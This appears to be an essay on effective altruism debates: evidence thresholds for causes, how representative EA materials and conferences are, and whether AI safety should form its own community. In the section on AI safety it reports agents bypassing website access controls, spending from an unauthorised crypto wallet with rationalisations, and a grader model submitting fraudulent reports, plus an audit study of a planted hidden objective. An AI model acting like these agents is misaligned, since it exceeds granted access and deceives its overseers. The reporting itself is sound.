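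Savoie also needs a way to set the threshold that doesn't simply suit the causes he already likes. Charity Entrepreneurship gives empirical evidence more weight than most effective altruists do, but it works on animals, where trials are scarce, and it has run a programme on biosecurity. A threshold low enough to admit those causes may admit some AI safety projects too. He could reply that efforts to prevent pandemics also help against ordinary outbreaks, which happen often enough for people to learn from them. That distinction would be principled because it depends on whether a project gets feedback, not on which cause it belongs to.

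A sharp cut-off has another disadvantage. If one new study moved a project from just below the threshold to just above it, the project's expected value would jump from zero to the full amount, however large, even though the evidence had barely changed. The discount Savoie described in 2025 avoids this jump, but it allows very large numbers back into the calculation.

### Whether AI safety still falls below it

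Savoie didn't mention AI safety when he described the threshold, and his 2025 answer was about expected value in general. Applying the threshold to AI today therefore takes his argument further than he did, and the evidence has changed a great deal since 2023.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. One agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment from it. It reasoned at first that it could use the wallet because the details were public, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

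These are records of real events, so the claim that capable AI systems sometimes get around human controls now passes any sensible threshold. None of the incidents comes close to human extinction, and people who expect extinction still have to argue from present systems to much more powerful ones. But someone can now make a case for AI safety without mentioning trillions of future people. MacAskill starts his case for more work on AI from its very rapid progress, and a person who cares only about the next twenty years could do the same.

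Evidence that a risk exists doesn't show that a particular programme reduces it. Malaria was known to kill people long before anyone had shown that handing out nets saved lives, and GiveWell recommends net charities because of the trials on nets. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its automated grading and extended its monitoring. Those steps are sensible, but to show that they work, the company would need to compare how often its agents misbehaved before and after, with equally good detection in both periods. Otherwise better monitoring could make the problem look worse just because it caught more cases.

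Feedback on AI safety is also slower than the number of incidents suggests. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The latest happened on 6 October and was public within ten days, which is encouraging. But in that case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models had tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it found in an evaluation.

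Some safety research has produced clearer results. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The experiment shows that people can test at least some safety methods and find out when they fail. But the researchers had planted the objective themselves, and auditors might not catch one that arose by accident in a more capable model.

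A donor also has to check whether the money changes anything. AI companies want to sell reliable products and would do some safety work without donations, as sceptics of AI safety often point out. The same question applies to Savoie's charities, since a vaccination reminder does no good if the parents would have gone to the clinic without it. But a charity can send reminders to some villages and not others, and count the vaccinated children in each. A donor who wants that kind of evidence for AI safety could pay for a tool that detects misbehaving agents and compare how many it catches with how many the company's own monitoring catches.

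## Representing many causes, or giving each its own community

Effective altruists who disagree about longtermism still share a name, a conference series and an introductory handbook, so someone has to decide how much space each cause gets. In *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, Savoie (2018) argued that public material presented as "EA" should reflect the views of a suitably broad selection of effective altruists. He gave the example of someone who is convinced that Fair Trade is the best cause and starts telling people that EA is all about Fair Trade. Even if they had reached that view by the movement's own methods, they would be misrepresenting the movement, because few other members share it.

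### What Savoie objected to in 2018

Savoie's most public example was the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook*. He quoted a reader who found that AI took up 45.7% of the pages on causes. In both the article on animals and the one on global poverty, more than half the text was about why the reader might not choose that cause. The Handbook's editor apologised in the comments for not consulting more widely, not making clear that the Centre had chosen the contents, and not including more engaging material on poverty and animals.

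Savoie also counted the hours of talks at EA Global in 2018 and found 11.5 on existential risk (about 61%), 4.5 on animals (24%) and 3 on global poverty (16%). He left out general talks on subjects such as careers, though he thought many of these were really about existential risk. By the conference curator's count, 25% of talks were on AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% on animals and 14% on global health, with the rest on policy, rationality and other subjects. Even without those other subjects, catastrophic risks would make up only about 42% of the curator's count. The two must have classified some talks differently, and counting hours gave more weight to long talks. Global poverty came last of the three causes in both counts.

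Savoie worried that the imbalance would reinforce itself. He went to only every second conference, partly because of it, and said that many leading people in poverty work didn't go at all. If 500 people who favour near-term causes and 500 who favour long-term ones attend a conference, and a fifth of the first group drops out each year, then after three years about two thirds of attendees will favour long-term causes, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of attendees would then seem to justify the programme that led the others to leave.

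In a later forum answer, Savoie said that he expected to be less involved in the movement, though no less focused on doing good. He blamed an intellectual slowdown and "perceived hostility towards near-term causes", which he considered the most impactful. He missed debates about new causes and practical questions, such as what share of effective altruists should earn to give (take a well-paid job in order to donate). He said he used to learn more per minute from the EA Forum than from a good nonfiction book, but that this had become less true. His reasons fit the pattern he had described, though we can't tell from one person's account how many others left.

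Savoie complained that people said the whole movement had plenty of money when they meant work on the far future. That could discourage someone from earning to give for a malaria charity that could still use the donations.

The complaint about local chapters had the weakest evidence. Savoie wrote that chapter building was "fairly tightly controlled" and aimed mostly at producing effective altruists who focus on AI and the far future. A member of the Centre's staff, who had helped start the Boston group, remembered only one request to focus on a particular cause. It came from Giving What We Can, which then worked only on global poverty, and the group turned it down. Savoie replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had told a chapter what to work on, but he had heard from organisers that chapters focused on the far future were more likely to get money and attention, and this affects which groups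 grow.

Savoie thought some of the movement was skewed, but he praised the EA Forum, the movement's Facebook jobs group, its Wikipedia page and MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for covering a fair range of causes.

### Three remedies and their costs

Savoie's most permissive remedy would let anyone publish an "EA handbook", even one about a single cause. Nobody would need to enforce anything, and he expected the versions that matched members' views to spread furthest. The drawback is that the Fair Trade enthusiast could publish one too, and newcomers might believe it.

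A stricter remedy would require anything that looks representative of EA to give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty, without favouring one organisation. Savoie admitted that the exact ratios would be hard to calculate and would change whenever the movement took up a new cause. A 20% minimum for each cause would be impossible to meet with more than five causes.

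The rule is also weaker than it looks. By Savoie's own count, EA Global in 2018 broke it only because poverty fell 48 minutes short. If the organisers had moved those 48 minutes from existential risk to poverty, the conference would have complied while still spending 56% of its time on existential risk. That would probably not have satisfied him.

Finally, he proposed that movement-building organisations aim for "cause indifference", for example by consulting each other before holding events or publishing material on the movement's behalf. He thought this would avoid duplicated work and improve the odds of finding Cause X. But many established organisations already favour a cause, and nobody could force them to consult the others.

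The stricter rule could instead rely on data about members' views, which raises the question of whom to ask. Savoie preferred a large random sample to a survey of leaders whom one organisation had picked, but he was open to giving experienced members more weight. One commenter suggested weighting each answer by the square root of the person's karma, the score that forum users earn from votes, so that someone with 10,000 points would count ten times as much as someone with 100. Savoie replied that this would still favour people who like research and discussion over the staff of a charity like New Incentives, who were busy handing out cash in Nigeria. He suggested an index that also included years of involvement, hours per week and the share of income donated.

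### From fair shares to separate communities

In 2018 Savoie did not propose splitting the movement. He mentioned that some people wanted a different conference, but he gave separate AI and poverty chapters as an example of the duplication that consultation could prevent. One commenter asked whether people put off by the focus on the far future should "split off". Another suggested separate organisations for costly services such as career coaching, while still sharing outreach, the forum and the conferences.

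By June 2023 Savoie had moved closer to favoring separate communities. He thought the movement was diverse enough to support several, and he sketched four. Two would form around questions (how to give effectively and how to have an impactful career) and two around answers (reducing existential risk from AI and helping animals). A newcomer to a local chapter could then see what it was for. A chapter funded by the giving community would run fundraisers and sign people up to donate, while one funded by the AI community would help people find work on existential risk.

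He called these "sub-communities", and he didn't ask any of them to give up the name "effective altruism". When a reader asked what should happen in practice, he suggested an EA conference on global health and development and more openness about what each organisation does.

Savoie classed Charity Entrepreneurship as focused on questions and 80,000 Hours as focused on answers, which some readers thought was unfair. Both organisations listed about five areas, and an 80,000 Hours staff member pointed out that any organisation has to act on a provisional answer. Savoie replied that 80,000 Hours had put AI first almost since its founding, whereas his own organisation didn't rank its main areas and kept adding new ones. He accepted that the difference was one of degree. His comparison favoured his own organisation by presenting it as the more open-minded one, but 80,000 Hours later decided to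 concentrate on AI, which suggests that he had judged it correctly.

His request for openness is easier to act on. In *EA organizations should have a transparent scope*, Savoie (2023) asked organisations to say which causes and activities they would cover over the next 12 months and to mention anything that might surprise people, without having to justify their choices. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours was putting only about 20% of its effort into areas other than existential risk and building the movement. One reader, who had been referring people interested in public health to 80,000 Hours, was surprised and a little nervous.

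Another commenter thought that organisations seeking rich donors might find such frankness bad for their branding, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism already explained itself well enough. Savoie disagreed about the Centre, because he couldn't find a recent public budget. The Centre later published one for 2023.

### Many funders instead of one

A movement can also protect a variety of causes by having a variety of funders. Savoie told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that he wanted something like an incubator for foundations, where donors would learn to make good decisions themselves. He wanted 25 independent foundations with somewhat different values and views about evidence, perhaps meeting in "funding circles", rather than 25 that all hand their money to the same adviser. He thought this would avoid relying heavily on a few funders, which had made the collapse of FTX so damaging. Charity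 Entrepreneurship had already started a training programme for foundations, with about two full-time staff.

His other lessons from FTX included improving governance and assuming less about future money. But he didn't want the movement to become afraid of small risks. A failed charity might waste two years of two founders' time and perhaps half a million dollars, which he thought was acceptable because a few charities do so much good.

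If 25 funders each gave the same amount, losing one would cost charities 4% of their income. The movement is far from this because Coefficient Giving is much larger than the other funders. Training more donors won't change this much unless some of them are very rich. Having many funders also makes it easier for a bad project to get money, since only one has to say yes. Even so, a neglected cause has a better chance of funding from 25 people who think differently from each other than from one committee, and nobody has to measure the movement's opinion first.

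### The longtermists' case for separation

Some of the strongest arguments for separation come from people who prioritise existential risk. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argued that recruiters for this work should talk less about effective altruism and longtermism and more about the danger itself. The fear that a few reckless people with powerful technology could soon kill everyone is enough to motivate even someone with no interest in charity. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, but was giving a personal view.

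*Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* makes a similar point about the chain of reasoning from effective altruism to longtermism, then to existential risk, then to biosecurity. People can drop out at every step. If half of them continue each time, only one in eight reaches biosecurity, and some of those who dropped out might have been happy to work on it from the start.

Zabel also thought separate brands might be fairer to people working on other causes. Some who worked on global health or animals felt that longtermists were damaging their reputations and taking over events such as EA Global. Zabel was also uneasy about honesty, because it seemed "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Savoie had made much the same complaint five years earlier, from the perspective of people who favoured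 other causes.

But Zabel wanted only a medium-sized shift in recruitment for a few years. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and Zabel wanted to keep that route open.

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) proposed that AI safety should grow among AI researchers, while effective altruism should grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. The two would then be related roughly as effective altruism and global health already are. One commenter compared effective altruism to a university, which students leave once they have learnt what they need.

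Global health is a large field that depends little on the movement. Another commenter estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, equal to less than 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health. People in global health therefore have plenty of other places to go if they stop feeling welcome in the movement. AI safety developed largely inside the movement, so people in that field had more to build before they could leave.

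### What separation could cost

The main objection is that people recruited to fight one danger may not move on when something else becomes more important. In a comment on Zabel's essay, Jelle Donders argued that effective altruists will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but that concern about existential risk doesn't similarly lead people to effective altruism. Ollie Base suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and only told people that good charities were extremely effective, the movement might have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI. As an example of how the aims could diverge, Zabel wrote that protecting the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than reducing the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

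Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, had a related worry about organisations switching from the language of longtermism to that of "global catastrophic risks", as Open Philanthropy had done when it renamed Zabel's team. Barnes thought the change might attract more resources but harm the community's reasoning and longtermist work that isn't about catastrophes. So someone can want AI safety to have its own institutions and still want people to remember why they chose that cause.

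Separate communities could also miss work that falls between them. A commenter on Barnes's proposal, who was writing about what very capable AI would mean for animals, thought AI safety researchers had paid far too little attention to nonhuman species. People who know about farmed animals could help with that, but are less likely to if they never meet anyone who works on AI.

Separate communities would be hardest on people who haven't chosen a cause, because a conference on AI safety won't help them decide between AI and malaria. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* offers a partial solution in which each field would get its own equivalent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, while general EA conferences would be mainly for undecided people, advisers, and a few key people from each field. This would work only if experienced people kept coming to the general events after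 their own field had better ones. Some might come to recruit, which would bring back the honesty problem Zabel raised.

### Whether it has already happened

MacAskill once argued that AI safety should have its own movement so that it didn't "eat" effective altruism. In late 2025 he wrote that AI safety had become a field with its own momentum and institutions, but that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. According to an EA Forum post, most support for university AI safety groups now comes from Kairos, an organisation that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

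The critic who accused 80,000 Hours of declaring that it had finished comparing causes has described what this can feel like. A local EA group takes a neutral name and holds a retreat for about 25 people. Only three or four are vegan or vegetarian, though the critic would once have expected about 70%. A talk on earning to give gets polite nods and basic questions about whether charity works, and almost everything else is about AI. The critic admits to having fictionalised the retreat, so it isn't evidence of how common such events are.

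The critic also argues, more usefully, that organisations that play down their values to win allies may forget why they wanted them, especially if their new staff never shared those values. The critic still accepts that people working on AI safety needn't advertise their connection to effective altruism, and that building broad alliances is often sensible.

A student at a university with both an EA group and an AI safety group can explore several causes and then specialise. If the AI safety group has replaced the EA group, the student has lost the place to compare causes. Savoie's 2023 plan depends on communities built around questions, like EA groups, surviving alongside those built around answers, like AI safety groups. On many campuses, the EA groups seem to be losing out.

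### Whose opinion should count

Money and conference time are still spread very unevenly across causes. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, with 18% for global health, would narrowly fail Savoie's 20% test. But he meant the test for material meant to represent effective altruists, and a funder claims only to spend its money well. If its staff are right about AI, matching their grants to a survey would do less good than their current choices.

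In 2023, the organisers of EA Global Boston told a commenter on Barnes's post that they expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15% of the content. That seems generous for the expected attendance, but the attendance figure leaves out the people who, as Savoie points out, have stopped coming.

Surveys of the whole movement avoid part of this problem, but their results depend on the question asked. A handbook based on people's top priorities in the 2024 survey might leave out mental health, while one based on the causes they thought deserved at least some resources would give it a chapter.

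A majority can also be wrong about what does the most good. One commenter on *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* thought that even if 90% of experienced effective altruists agreed on a cause, focusing heavily on it would make the movement worse at changing its mind. The commenter suspected that such agreement would be at least as much a sign of groupthink as of a good argument. Under strict representation, as with Savoie's list of candidates for Cause X, a cause without supporters gets no space, which makes it harder for that cause to win supporters.

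A claim about what effective altruists think should still be judged by their opinions. The Fair Trade enthusiast may be right about Fair Trade and can say so under their own name. The Centre for Effective Altruism could likewise have published a handbook that was nearly half about AI and called it its own view of the most important causes, so that readers would have known whose opinion they were getting.
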